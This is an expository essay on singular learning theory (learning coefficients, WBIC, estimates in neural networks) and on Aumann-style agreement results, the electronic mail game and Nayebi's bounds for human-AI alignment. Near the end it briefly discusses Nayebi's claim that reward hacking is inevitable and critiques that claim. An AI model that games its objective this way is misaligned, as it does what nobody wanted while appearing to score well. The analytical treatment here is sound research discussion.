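A Bayesian can compare models by their *free energy* F, which is minus the logarithm of the model's average probability for the data over the prior. A lower F means the model predicted the data better. After n observations, the data multiply a parameter's weight by about exp(−nK) relative to the best parameters, so the parameters that still have substantial weight are roughly those with K below 1/n. The smaller their share of the prior, the higher the free energy.

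In a regular model, these parameters fill a small ball with a radius of about 1/√n. Its share of the prior is about n^(−d/2), which adds (d/2) log n to F. In a singular model the share can shrink more slowly. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved that

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term,

where L is the average loss of the best parameters on the data, meaning minus the log of the probability they give to each observation. The *learning coefficient* λ is a positive rational number, at most d/2, and the *multiplicity* m is a whole number from 1 to d.

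For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives

F = nL + (d/2) log n + a bounded random term.

Apart from the bounded term, this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and statisticians still use to choose between models. The BIC uses the loss of the fitted parameters in place of L, which changes the total by a bounded amount. The learning coefficient λ also determines the expected KL error on a new observation, which is about λ/n, so a singular model can predict better than its number of parameters suggests.

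Two functions show the difference. Let a and b each lie between −1 and 1. If K = a² + b², the settings with K below one millionth fill about 0.00008% of the square, and λ = 1. If K = a²b², K is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The settings with K below one millionth then fill about 0.8% of the square, and λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At n = 1,000,000, the BIC's penalty for two parameters is 13.8 nats, while the correct penalty for the cross is 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 nats, up to a constant.

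### A two-parameter network

Consider a network with one hidden unit,

y = a tanh(bx) + noise,

where x and the noise both come from the standard bell curve. The function tanh stays close to its argument near zero and levels off at ±1. Suppose the prior is uniform on the same square.

If the true output is zero, K is about a²b²/2 when b is small, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as on the cross. If the true a and b are both nonzero, unlimited data determine them up to flipping both signs. K is then shaped like a bowl around the true setting, so λ = 1 = d/2 and the BIC is right. This holds for any nonzero a and b, however small.

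Let both be 0.1. For small b, the output is

a tanh(bx) ≈ abx − (ab³/3)x³.

The slope ab is 0.01. The standard error of an estimated slope is about 1/√n, which equals 0.01 at n = 10,000. With much less data, the learner cannot distinguish the network from one that always outputs zero.

The slope determines only the product of a and b. A network with a = 0.02 and b = 0.5 has the same slope, and only the x³ term can distinguish it from this one. Most of that term acts like a further change in slope. The remainder is proportional to x³ − 3x, which has a variance of 6, so the remainder's typical size is √6 × ab³/3, or about 0.00008. This equals 1/√n at n ≈ 150 million. The learner therefore needs more than 10⁸ observations to determine a and b separately, and λ = 1 cannot describe its behaviour before then.

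We can check these estimates by computing how fast the share of the prior that still has appreciable weight falls at each sample size n. We measure this share by Z(n), the average of exp(−nK) over the prior. The effective learning coefficient at n is the slope of −log Z(n) against log n. The table gives approximate values for a = b = 0.1, ignoring the noise in any particular dataset.

| Observations | Effective coefficient |
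|---|---|
| 10² | 0.3 |
| 10⁴ | 0.5 |
| 10⁶ | 0.6 |
| 10⁸ | 0.7 |
| 10⁹ | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.0 |

At 100 observations the value is below 1/2 because the log log n term still matters. Between 10⁴ and 10⁸ observations, the data determine the product ab but leave a long curve of possible pairs (a, b), so the value is 1/2, the contribution of one parameter. Around 10⁹ the posterior concentrates on a small part of this curve, and the volume temporarily falls faster than either limiting formula implies. The regular value is accurate by 10¹⁰.

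For other small values, the two thresholds are about 1/(ab)² and 1.5/(a²b⁶). If a and b are both 0.01, they rise to 10⁸ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶. For any sample size, some true settings with λ = 1 still behave as if λ were 1/2, so convergence to the BIC is pointwise but not uniform. The limits also do not commute, because the effective coefficient goes to 1 if n goes to infinity before a and b go to zero, and to 1/2 in the opposite order.

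The usual relation between a recovery point and its neighbours is reversed here. The classical formula holds at all true settings except a set with prior probability zero. Yet over a wide range of sample sizes, the exceptional value of λ describes the settings near a = b = 0 better than their own value does.

### When the truth approaches the singular point

*The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* (Watanabe and Amari, 2002) studies a joint limit in which the truth moves towards the singular point as the sample size n grows. The model predicts y from a weighted sum of N features and multiplies the whole sum by an extra parameter a. The KL divergence between the truth and the zero function is c/n, for a fixed c.

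The expected prediction error is then a constant divided by n, and the constant depends on c. At c = 0 the constant is 1/2, whatever N is. As c grows, it approaches N/2, the value for an ordinary regression on the same features. With four or more features it stays below N/2, so the redundancy helps whatever c is. With two features it exceeds N/2 once c is above about 3.9, then approaches N/2 from above. With three it exceeds N/2 only when c is between about 7 and 23. A small singular model can therefore predict worse than a regular one when the truth is near the singular point but not at it. The coefficient of 1.3 in the table also exceeds the regular value, though it comes from a different calculation.

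Watanabe and Amari also point out that the model with the lowest free energy is not always the best predictor. For any fixed c, the zero function has the lower free energy once n is large enough, because the larger model's better fit reduces its free energy by only about c nats, while its penalty grows as ½ log n. With N = 4 and c = 10, the zero function therefore has the lower free energy in the limit, even though its error is 10/n and the larger model's is below 2/n.

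The same trade-off occurs within a single posterior. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* explains that, with finite data, the posterior can give more weight to a simple, slightly wrong solution than to a complex, exact one. Suppose the simple solution has K = 0.001 and a learning coefficient of 10, while the exact one has a coefficient of 20. Relative to the exact solution, the simple one loses 0.001n nats of log posterior weight through its inaccuracy and gains 10 log n through its lower coefficient. Ignoring constant terms, it has more weight until n reaches about 117,000. An estimate of which mechanism has the most weight in a Bayesian network's posterior therefore applies to a particular amount of data.

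### A small misspecification that reverses a belief

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, October 2026) applies the theory to people who have several explanations for the same facts. It proves that a Bayesian's belief concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest *local learning coefficient*, which describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks around a given solution.

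In the main example, a worker has an unsuccessful career, with two measures of performance that both average zero. The worker believes the averages are q(c − ½) and q(q − c), where q is ability and c is the quality of the circumstances, both between 0 and 1. (Jin allows thresholds other than ½.) Two explanations fit perfectly. Either the worker has no ability (q = 0) and c can be anything, or q and c are both exactly ½ and bad circumstances cancel out real ability.

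K grows as q² around the no-ability line, so the nearly optimal parameters there form a strip with a width of about 1/√n. Around the point q = c = ½, they form a disc with an area of about 1/n. The local coefficients are 1/2 for the line and 1 for the point, so the odds in favour of no ability grow roughly as √n. After 10,000 observations, this is a factor of about 100, although both explanations fit the data equally well. The prior changes these odds only by a constant factor.

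An explanation that needs more coincidences can still win if they don't have to be as exact. If K grows as the square of the distance in some direction, that direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient. Growth as the fourth power adds only 1/4, and as the sixth power 1/6. When Jin replaces (c − ½) and (q − c) with their cubes, the point q = c = ½ has a coefficient of 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, less than the 1/2 of the no-ability line, so the worker comes to blame circumstances.

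Jin's example of misspecification adds a third measure to this version. The worker believes that a mismatch between ability and circumstances brings a penalty, so in the worker's model the third measure averages −q²(q − c)². Its true average is τ. The model is correct when τ = 0, but when τ is positive, the worker receives a small reward that the model does not allow for. The same two explanations fit best in both cases.

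At τ = 0, the penalty makes K grow as the fourth power of the mismatch q − c near the point q = c = ½. The coefficient is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, still below 1/2, so the worker blames circumstances. If τ is positive, K gains the term τq²(q − c)², which is quadratic in the mismatch. The coefficient then rises to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, which is above 1/2, and the worker comes to believe they have no ability. This happens for every positive τ, however small, so the limiting belief is discontinuous at τ = 0.

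The belief of a worker with finite data changes more gradually. The data can reveal a reward of size τ only when n is above about 1/τ². Beyond that point, comparing the volumes around the two explanations gives odds in favour of blaming circumstances of roughly

1/(τ^(1/2) × n^(1/6)),

up to constant and random factors. The odds turn against circumstances at around n = 1/τ³, which is a million observations for τ = 0.01 and a billion for τ = 0.001. The change is slow, since 64 times as many observations only halve the odds. If τ goes to zero first, the worker ends up blaming circumstances, and if n goes to infinity first, the worker ends up believing in having no ability. In a joint limit with nτ³ held fixed, the odds settle at an intermediate level.

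The two explanations make identical predictions about the current job, so this discontinuity does not affect how well the worker predicts it. It can affect decisions about other jobs. In another of Jin's examples, a worker with no ability has nothing to gain from moving, while one held back by demanding circumstances should pay to move somewhere less demanding.

The theory may also not cover a misspecified model. The proofs require K to grow at least in proportion to the average squared change in the data's log-probability as the parameters move away from the best ones. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, notes that this always holds if the model can represent the truth or is regular, but can fail when a singular model cannot represent the truth, which may well be the case for trained networks.

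### Why the temperature rises with the data

Using the expansion of F requires λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's 2012 paper solves this problem by using a posterior at a higher temperature. At temperature T, the learner raises the probability of the data to the power 1/T before multiplying it by the prior. The ordinary posterior has T = 1. As T goes to infinity, the data lose their influence and the posterior approaches the prior.

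When there are plenty of data, parameters drawn from the warm posterior have a total loss of about nL + λT. For a regular model this is dT/2, or T/2 for each parameter, as in the statistical physics of a system with d quadratic energy terms. The free energy needs λ log n instead, so the two agree if

T = log n.

The match also follows from an exact identity: the free energy equals the expected total loss averaged over all inverse temperatures 1/T from 0 to 1. The excess loss is λ divided by the inverse temperature, as long as the inverse temperature is well above 1/n. Averaged over the same range, the excess loss is λ log n, which is also its value at an inverse temperature of 1/log n. Watanabe proved that for any dataset exactly one temperature makes the expected loss equal the free energy, and that the ratio of this temperature to log n goes to 1 as n grows.

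The expected total loss at T = log n is the *widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (WBIC). For regular models it differs from the BIC by an amount that goes to zero, so it has exact recovery too. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) used both criteria to choose between two causal models. At a regular parameter setting, both clearly favoured the same model, by margins of roughly 170 to 330. At a singular setting, where the models were nearly equivalent, the WBIC scored them almost equally, while the BIC favoured the one with fewer parameters.

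Setting T = log n is a compromise between two errors. At T = 1, the excess loss is about as large as its random variation between datasets, so one dataset gives little information about λ. Raising T helps because the excess grows in proportion to T, while the variation grows at most as √T. But the posterior at temperature T behaves roughly like an ordinary posterior with n/T observations, so T has to grow much more slowly than n. With T = log n, accuracy improves slowly as n grows. If λ = 1, the random error can be as much as 19% of the excess at n = 10⁶ and 13% at n = 10¹².

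The WBIC depends on the constant in front of log n. A formula in *Learning under Singularity* (2024) implies that the penalty doubles at T = 2 log n, which could change the model selected. An estimate of λ avoids this problem because it divides the excess by T. The WBIC also omits the log log n term, as *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out. For the tanh network with a true output of zero, this omission makes the penalty at n = 10⁶ about 6.9 nats instead of 4.3.

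For a large network, researchers estimate the local coefficient around the solution that training found. They add a term that pulls the parameters towards that solution, sample from the warm posterior nearby, and compute

(average total loss of the samples − total loss of the solution)/T.

The sampler is usually gradient descent with added random noise. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) acknowledges that researchers often use a temperature other than log n because the sampler then behaves better. The choice of temperature can change the estimate. For the tanh network with a = b = 0.1 and a billion observations, log n is about 21, so an estimate at T = log n reflects only about 48 million observations. That estimate would be close to 0.6, whereas the effective coefficient at T = 1 is 1.3 and the limiting value is 1.

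Temperature and λ are also connected in the dynamics of noisy training. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) calculates how long noise takes to move a system from one low-loss region to another. This time depends on the height of the barrier between the regions and on a power of the temperature, with the exponent set by the learning coefficient λ. Applying the formula to changes in a network's behaviour would require showing that the regions correspond to different behaviour and that training follows the assumed dynamics.

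### Models that grow with the data

All of these results assume a fixed number of parameters as the data grow, but in practice developers with more data usually train larger models. The problem in preference fine-tuning came from a model with too few parameters. Having many parameters relative to the data also causes problems, even without a singularity.

Suppose y is a weighted sum of d independent features, each from the standard bell curve, plus noise with variance σ². The model is regular, so λ = d/2 and the fixed-d theory gives a prediction variance of about σ²d/n at a new point. The exact variance follows from the errors in the estimated weights. Their covariance matrix is σ² times the inverse of XᵀX, where X is the table of observed features. The average of that inverse is the identity matrix divided by n − d − 1, so least squares has an average prediction variance of

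σ²d/(n − d − 1).

If n goes to infinity with d fixed, this goes to zero and the fixed-d formula becomes exact. If n and d both go to infinity with d/n fixed at r < 1, this goes to σ²r/(1 − r).

| d/n | Fixed-d formula | Limit at that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1σ² | 0.11σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 1σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.9σ² | 9σ² |

The fixed-d formula is too low by 10% when the ratio r of parameters to observations is 0.1, and by a factor of ten when r is 0.9. Collecting more data does not remove this discrepancy if the number of parameters grows in proportion. The variance diverges as r approaches 1, and when there are more parameters than observations, least squares no longer has a unique solution. A prior that shrinks the weights towards zero prevents the divergence, but the error still depends on r.

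Neural networks can easily be past that point. Levine cites Zhang and colleagues, who showed that a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters can fit any labels for n inputs with k coordinates each. An expansion in which n goes to infinity first may still describe such a network if the data leave most of its parameters irrelevant, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Estimates at real sample sizes

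The most direct way to check an estimate is to compare it with a known coefficient, which is possible for deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in turn. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the local estimator, made this comparison for networks of several sizes. The suitable step size for the sampler varied widely, even among networks of similar size, but the experiments used one step size for each batch of networks. A diagnostic of how faithfully the sampler followed the posterior suggested that some estimates could be poor.

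*From Global to Local* (2025) extended the comparison to deep linear networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter gave the best estimates. However, the largest networks had parameters of a special form. For generic parameters, the comparison stopped at networks with about 10,000 parameters, because calculating the true coefficient for larger ones required too much computation.

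These tests show that sampling can work at scale, but deep linear networks are an unusually favourable case. The forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that in most other networks the limiting coefficient has little to do with what an estimator measures. Its example is a larger version of the tanh network, with 128 hidden units and 256 parameters, learning to output zero. Setting every output weight to zero leaves the 128 input weights free, and the limiting coefficient is 64, half of what the BIC assumes.

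The network's output is a sum of parts of degree 1, 3, 5 and so on. For tanh, the squared size of the part of degree k falls roughly as exp(−C√k), for some constant C. The number of parts that can be detected from n observations therefore grows only as the square of log n, and each adds at most about 1/2 to the effective coefficient. Reaching an effective coefficient of 64 would take more data than anyone could ever collect. The post conjectures that the effective coefficient grows at the same rate as this upper bound, which would make the free energy grow as the cube of log n. In the post's sampling experiment, the estimated coefficient grew roughly as the square of log n and showed no sign of levelling off.

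The upper bound is much more secure than the conjecture, which rests on a heuristic and one experiment. Sampling at low temperatures is also error-prone, as the post notes, and the example has a single input and a very simple target. Still, the example shows that a mathematically correct limit can be irrelevant at every feasible sample size. The estimates can still be useful because, according to the post, they measure how many directions in parameter space the data constrain at a given scale, which is what matters for prediction. But it is a mistake to treat this number as a property of the singularity.

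According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), researchers have since applied the local coefficient and related methods to much larger models, including Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. Nobody knows the exact coefficients of such models, so the estimates can't be checked against them. Two estimates are comparable only if they use similar values of n/T, because otherwise a difference could come from the scale of the measurement rather than the networks.

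## Agreement between agents who lack exact common knowledge

Two learners who have seen different data usually hold different beliefs. If they tell each other their conclusions and treat what they hear as evidence, the gap should narrow. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that their posteriors for an event are equal if they start from the same *prior* (the probabilities they hold before receiving any private information) and those posteriors are common knowledge.

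An event is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. This is the recovery point, and people who communicate over an unreliable channel may never reach it. Two papers published in 1989 appear to conflict about what happens close to this point. One shows that people who are many levels deep in mutual knowledge act as if they had never communicated, while the other shows that people who nearly have common knowledge nearly agree.

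### Why every level matters

Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, with equal probability. Alice learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what the other can observe. The event of interest is that the card is a 1 or a 4.

If the card is the 1, Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice knows Bob's posterior because she knows the card is not the 4. Bob knows Alice's posterior because it would be 1/2 whether the card was low or high. They still disagree, and the theorem does not apply because Bob thinks the card could be the 3, in which case Alice would not know his posterior.

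If Bob announces his 1/3, both learn that everyone has ruled out the 4. Alice then announces 1/2. Her 1/2 gave Bob no new information before he spoke, but he can now infer that the card is not the 3, because with a 3 she would have announced 0 after hearing his 1/3. His posterior rises to 1/2 and they agree.

In the proof of the theorem, common knowledge of the posteriors implies that there is a set of states F that both people recognise whenever it occurs, and that throughout F Alice's posterior is r and Bob's is s. Alice's information divides F into pieces. The event has probability r in each piece, so averaging over the pieces gives it probability r in F as a whole. The same argument for Bob gives s. Since they share a prior, r and s are both the prior probability of the event given F, so they are equal.

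### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that many levels of knowledge can fall far short of common knowledge. Alice and Bob each choose A or B. The world is in state a or state b, and their payoffs are symmetric:

| State | Own choice | Payoff if the other picks A | Payoff if the other picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | 2 | 0 |
| a | B | −4 | 0 |
| b | A | 0 | 0 |
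| b | B | −4 | 2 |

Two agents do best if both choose A in state a and both choose B in state b, but an agent who chooses B alone does badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* assigns a probability of 0.51 to state a and 0.49 to state b.

Only Alice sees the state. In state b, her computer automatically sends Bob a message, his confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability e, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, then chooses an action. At e = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average in state b.

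In state a, A is at least as good for Alice as B whatever Bob does, so suppose she chooses it. If Bob receives no message, either the state is a or Alice's message got lost. At e = 0.01, the probability he gives to state a is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.0049), or about 0.99, so he chooses A too.

Now suppose that the state is b and that Alice sent one message but received no reply. Her own message got lost with probability e. Alternatively, it arrived and Bob's reply got lost, which has probability (1 − e)e. She therefore gives the loss of her own message a probability of

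e/(e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e),

which is about 0.5025 at e = 0.01. In that case Bob received nothing and chooses A. Even if he would choose B in the other case, her expected payoff from B is 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4, or about −1.02. Choosing A gives her 0, so she chooses A.

Bob is in the same position if he received one message, replied and heard nothing more. He gives probability 1/(2 − e) to the loss of his reply, in which case Alice is the player just described and chooses A. So Bob chooses A as well. The same argument applies at every number of messages, so the players never choose B. They earn 1.02 on average. If the state were common knowledge, both choosing B in state b would be an equilibrium, and they could earn 2.

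The whole argument depends on the probability 1/(2 − e). It stays above one half however small e is, because a missing reply is rare and the two explanations for it are almost equally likely.

### Two limits that do not commute

We can see which limits conflict by making the computers stop after at most K messages. A player who is still waiting for a message that should have come reasons as before and chooses A. But the player whose computer sends message K expects no reply and gives it a probability of 1 − e of arriving. That player can choose B (as long as e is below 1/3), and so can the recipient of message K. In the best equilibrium, the players therefore coordinate on B in state b with probability

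(1 − e)^K.

At e = 0.01, the probability (1 − e)^K is 99% with one message, 90% with ten, 37% with a hundred and 0.004% with a thousand. Its limit is 1 if e goes to 0 before K goes to infinity, and 0 if K goes to infinity first. If K grows as c/e while e goes to 0, the probability tends to exp(−c), which can be any number between 0 and 1 depending on c.

Rubinstein's result is thus the case in which K goes to infinity before e goes to zero. Each extra confirmation adds a level of knowledge when it arrives, but also another way for the players to end up in doubt.

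### Measuring closeness by probability

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with confident belief. An event is *common p-belief* between two people if both give it a probability of at least p, both give a probability of at least p to the event that both do so, and so on without end. They proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). At p = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.02.

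*Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1996) halved this bound to 1 − p. If it is common p-belief that Alice's posterior is r and Bob's is s, then there is a set of states for each agent, and each can tell whether their own set has occurred. Alice's posterior is r throughout her set, and Bob's is s throughout his. Given either set, the other has a probability of at least p. Let q be the probability of the event given that both sets occur. Then r and s both lie between pq and pq + (1 − p), so they differ by at most 1 − p.

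Neeman also gives an example that reaches the bound, so no better bound is possible. It has three states. At p = 0.99, state 2 has a probability of about 0.98, and states 1 and 3 have about 0.01 each. Alice can tell only whether the state is 3, and Bob only whether it is 1. In state 2, Alice is certain that the state is 1 or 2, while Bob gives this a probability of 0.99.

The bound is the same for every event and every number of states, so agreement converges uniformly as p goes to 1. This is consistent with Rubinstein's result, because the state of the electronic mail game never comes close to being common p-belief. For each possible history, one of the players cannot tell it from the history one message shorter. Any set of histories in state b that might support common p-belief has a shortest member. In that history, one player assigns a probability of at least 1/(2 − e) to the next shorter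 history, which is outside the set, and therefore at most (1 − e)/(2 − e) to the set itself. At e = 0.01 this upper limit is about 0.4975, so state b is never common p-belief for any p above 0.4975, however many messages are sent.

Choosing B is worthwhile only if a player thinks the other will choose it with probability at least 2/3, because the possible loss is twice the possible gain. To coordinate, the players would need the state to be common p-belief at p = 2/3. If there is a single message and no replies, its arrival is common p-belief at p = 0.99. Alice then never knows that Bob knows the state, so the players have fewer levels of knowledge, but they are much closer to common knowledge in Monderer and Samet's sense. Whether continuity holds depends on the choice of distance, as it does for natural latents.

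### Three definitions that agree only at certainty

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) compares three ways to weaken "knows" to "believes with probability at least p". The three are equivalent at p = 1, so they have the same exact recovery, but they differ at every p below 1.

An event is *iterated p-belief* when Alice believes it, Alice believes that Bob believes it, Alice believes that Bob believes that Alice believes it, and so on, and the same holds starting from Bob. Here "believes" means "assigns probability at least p". Common p-belief is stronger because it requires belief in conjunctions at every level, and a person can give each of two claims a probability of 0.9 but their conjunction only 0.8.

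These losses can accumulate. Morris constructs a world with about 5 × 10^13213 states in which an event is almost always iterated p-belief at p = 0.999 but never common p-belief, even at p = 0.501. In a world with n states, iterated p-belief guarantees common belief at the level 1 − 2ⁿ(1 − p). At p = 0.999, that level is 0.968 for five states but negative for ten, where it gives no guarantee. The two notions therefore converge as p goes to 1 in any fixed finite world, but not uniformly over worlds.

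*Weak common p-belief* requires only that the event would be common p-belief if people ignored some of their information. Morris shows that this is the notion that matters for agreement. Posteriors that are weak common p-belief differ by at most 2(1 − p). As a partial converse, if a finite event that combines one condition on each person's information is nowhere weak common p-belief, then there is some quantity for which the two people's expected values differ by (1 − p)/2 whenever the event occurs.

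This explains why the electronic mail game prevents coordination but not agreement. Suppose Alice attended only to the state and Bob only to whether any message had arrived. State b would then be common p-belief at p = 0.99 whenever Bob had received a message. In the actual game it is therefore weak common p-belief at 0.99, and Alice and Bob agree about the state, since both are certain of it after one message. But a player who has seen that a reply is missing cannot ignore that when choosing an action. Extra information can therefore harm coordination, but it does not weaken the guarantee of agreement.

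### Objections to the electronic mail game

It is hard to believe that two people would still choose A after fifty confirmations, partly because the result depends on exact optimisation. Suppose Alice chooses B whenever the state is b, and Bob chooses B whenever he has received a message. At e = 0.01, their average payoffs are about 1.97 and 1.99. Only Alice could gain by departing from this rule, and only when she has had no reply. She would gain about 1 in those cases, but they make up less than 1% of all plays, so switching would raise her average payoff by only 0.0099. This gain shrinks in proportion to e as e goes to zero.

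If both players ignore average gains below 0.01, they can coordinate almost perfectly. But if Alice acts on such a gain, Bob has a reason to change what he does after receiving just one message, which gives Alice a reason to change what she does after two, and so on until they no longer coordinate. The exact equilibrium is discontinuous in e, while near-equilibria vary continuously with it.

People may also be unable to carry the reasoning that far. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) cites studies that put the human limit at four levels of reasoning about other minds, or at least seven in more natural tasks. A player who stops at seven levels might treat ten messages as good enough. This reply is less reassuring for artificial agents, which could in principle follow the induction much further.

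Changing the protocol makes a larger difference. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players symmetrically, and shows that they can then choose the riskier but more rewarding action if messages fail rarely enough. For example, suppose the mediator sends each player one message in state b, and each message is lost independently with probability e. A player who receives a message then assigns probability 1 − e to the other having received one too. With the payoffs above, they can coordinate on B for any e below 1/3. Designers should therefore concentrate on the protocol and its reliability rather than on the number of levels of knowledge.

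Morris (2002) shows in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold when the players choose whether to communicate. The failure is therefore not limited to two computers that send messages automatically, but it does require a protocol in which every message needs an answer.

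Others object to the way Aumann defined knowledge. The forum post *Contra Common Knowledge* cites a result by Dov Samet that the agreement theorem holds even if people are unaware of some of the things they do not know, provided that whatever they know is true and they know that they know it. A commenter replies that the theorem's conclusion is so counterintuitive that we should be suspicious of its formal definition of common knowledge. Neeman's bound partly answers this worry, since the conclusion does not depend on perfect certainty. But common p-belief at a high p is also demanding, and ordinary disagreements rarely meet that condition.

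### Priors that are almost the same

Aumann's other assumption, the shared prior, has its own continuity problem. Suppose Alice and Bob both give an emergency a probability of 0.001, and their priors differ only on whether a certain drug would work in one. Alice gives this a probability of 0.99 and Bob 0.01. Summed over all states, their priors differ by only about 0.002. But if an emergency occurs and this is common knowledge, their posterior probabilities that the drug will work differ by 0.98.

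If the absolute differences between two people's priors add up to v, and both give an event probability r, then after seeing the event their posteriors differ by at most v/(2r). This bound goes to zero with v for any fixed r. But for any fixed v, it grows without limit as r goes to zero, so agreement is not uniform over events. Nayebi suggests that AI systems trained on human-written text may have priors close to people's on average. That would ensure agreement in common situations but not in rare ones.

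### From agreement to alignment

In a 2005 paper, Scott Aaronson kept the common prior but required only approximate agreement. Two agents take turns announcing their current expectation of some quantity between 0 and 1. Aaronson proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expectations come within ε of each other after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of possible states of the world.

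This number follows from the fact that the average square of an estimate cannot exceed 1. When Alice announces her estimate, it is also the best estimate for an onlooker who has heard only the conversation. If Bob's updated estimate then differs from it by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square of Bob's estimate exceeds that of Alice's by at least δε². The same holds when Bob announces and Alice updates. Such a disagreement can therefore occur at most 1/(δε²) times. The limit is 1,000 messages for ε = δ = 0.1, and reducing ε to 0.01 raises it to 100,000.

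*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) builds a general model of alignment on this work. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness or honesty. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1, and a task has at most D states. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, each pair's expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. The agents need not share a prior.

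Several earlier frameworks are special cases of this criterion. Ziv Hellman studied exact agreement when priors are almost common. In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot does not initially know what it is.

| Framework | Objectives | Tolerances | Common prior |
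|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | One | ε = δ = 0 | Yes |
| Aaronson | One | Positive | Yes |
| Hellman | One | ε = δ = 0 | No |
| Debate | One or more | ε = δ = 0 | No |
| CIRL | One | Zero or positive | Yes |

(Read literally, the criterion fails at δ = 0, because no probability is above 1. Changing "above" to "at least" repairs it.)

The upper bound on the number of messages is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

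and the lower bound on the number of bits, for the hardest problems, is of order

MN² log(1/ε).

Both bounds go to infinity as ε goes to zero, but the upper bound grows much faster. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the lower bound and multiplies the second term of the upper bound by 10,000.

In a finite world, however, exact agreement requires only a finite amount of communication. Agents who share a prior can tell each other everything they have observed, which takes at most about log₂ D bits per agent for each objective, and they then agree exactly. The construction behind the lower bound gives each agent an input of n bits, and once the agents have sent all n, making ε smaller requires no further communication. The amount required is infinite only if the number of states grows without limit before ε reaches zero. The definition of agreement recovers Aumann's setting at ε = δ = 0, but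 the upper bound is uninformative there and so does not recover his theorem.

### How much the bounds establish

The proof of the upper bound has a gap when priors differ. It assumes that as long as two agents disagree, some message will surprise one of them and so rule out some states. This holds under a common prior, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if Alice and Bob have no private information and start with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the same event, no message can rule out any state, and they disagree forever. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that the agents' private information together identifies the true state and that their messages reveal it.

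The factor of N² in the lower bound is also doubtful. Nayebi shows that each pair of agents needs to exchange about log(1/ε) bits and then sums this over all pairs, but one message can serve many pairs. In Nayebi's construction the objective is a sum of the agents' inputs, so one agent could collect rounded inputs from the others and send back the total. A hundred agents would then need 198 messages, and the number of bits would grow only as N log(N/ε). The factor of M is less doubtful, because the objectives in the construction depend on separate inputs.

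Nayebi concludes that no method can align AI systems to all human values efficiently, and that developers should look for a small set of values on which people can agree. The lower bound supports this conclusion only if the number of values is enormous. For two agents, a thousand objectives and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, ignoring constant factors. Nayebi's example of an infeasible case has a separate objective for each state of a very large task.

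A stronger lower bound, proportional to D, applies when agents start with different priors and first establish a common one through messages that each shift beliefs only slightly. The D term is multiplied by the distance between the priors, so it goes smoothly to zero as that distance does.

The scaling is different for agents with limited computing power, which have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two priors differ by v, and the difference is concentrated in one rare state, the agents need at least about 1/v samples before their first message. The number of samples therefore rises as the priors get closer, reaching a million at v = 0.000001, although at v = 0 there is no difference to find. Nayebi infers from this that *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its stated objective while doing something nobody wanted, is inevitable when the number of states is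 large. But the criterion allows the agents to disagree with probability δ, so they can ignore any state much rarer than that. The inference is sound only for someone who cares about states too rare to affect the criterion. Consistent with this reading, Nayebi recommends testing the states where failure would be most serious, with separate values of ε and δ for each group of them.

For two agents of this kind with a common prior, ε = δ = 1/2 and a requirement that an observer could hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians, the upper bound is about 10 to the power of 10¹³ basic operations. Aaronson's bound for the same tolerances is eight messages, so nearly all of this computation comes from simulating ideal reasoning. An upper bound cannot show that agreement requires a lot of computation, because a better method might need far less.

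Critics can object that neither people nor AI systems are Bayesian. Nayebi answers that the model is deliberately a best case, and that anything requiring too many resources from ideal agents will require at least as many from real ones. This is a fair defence of the lower bounds, but a weaker defence of a claim that alignment is achievable, because that claim would have to hold for agents that do not update as the theorem requires.

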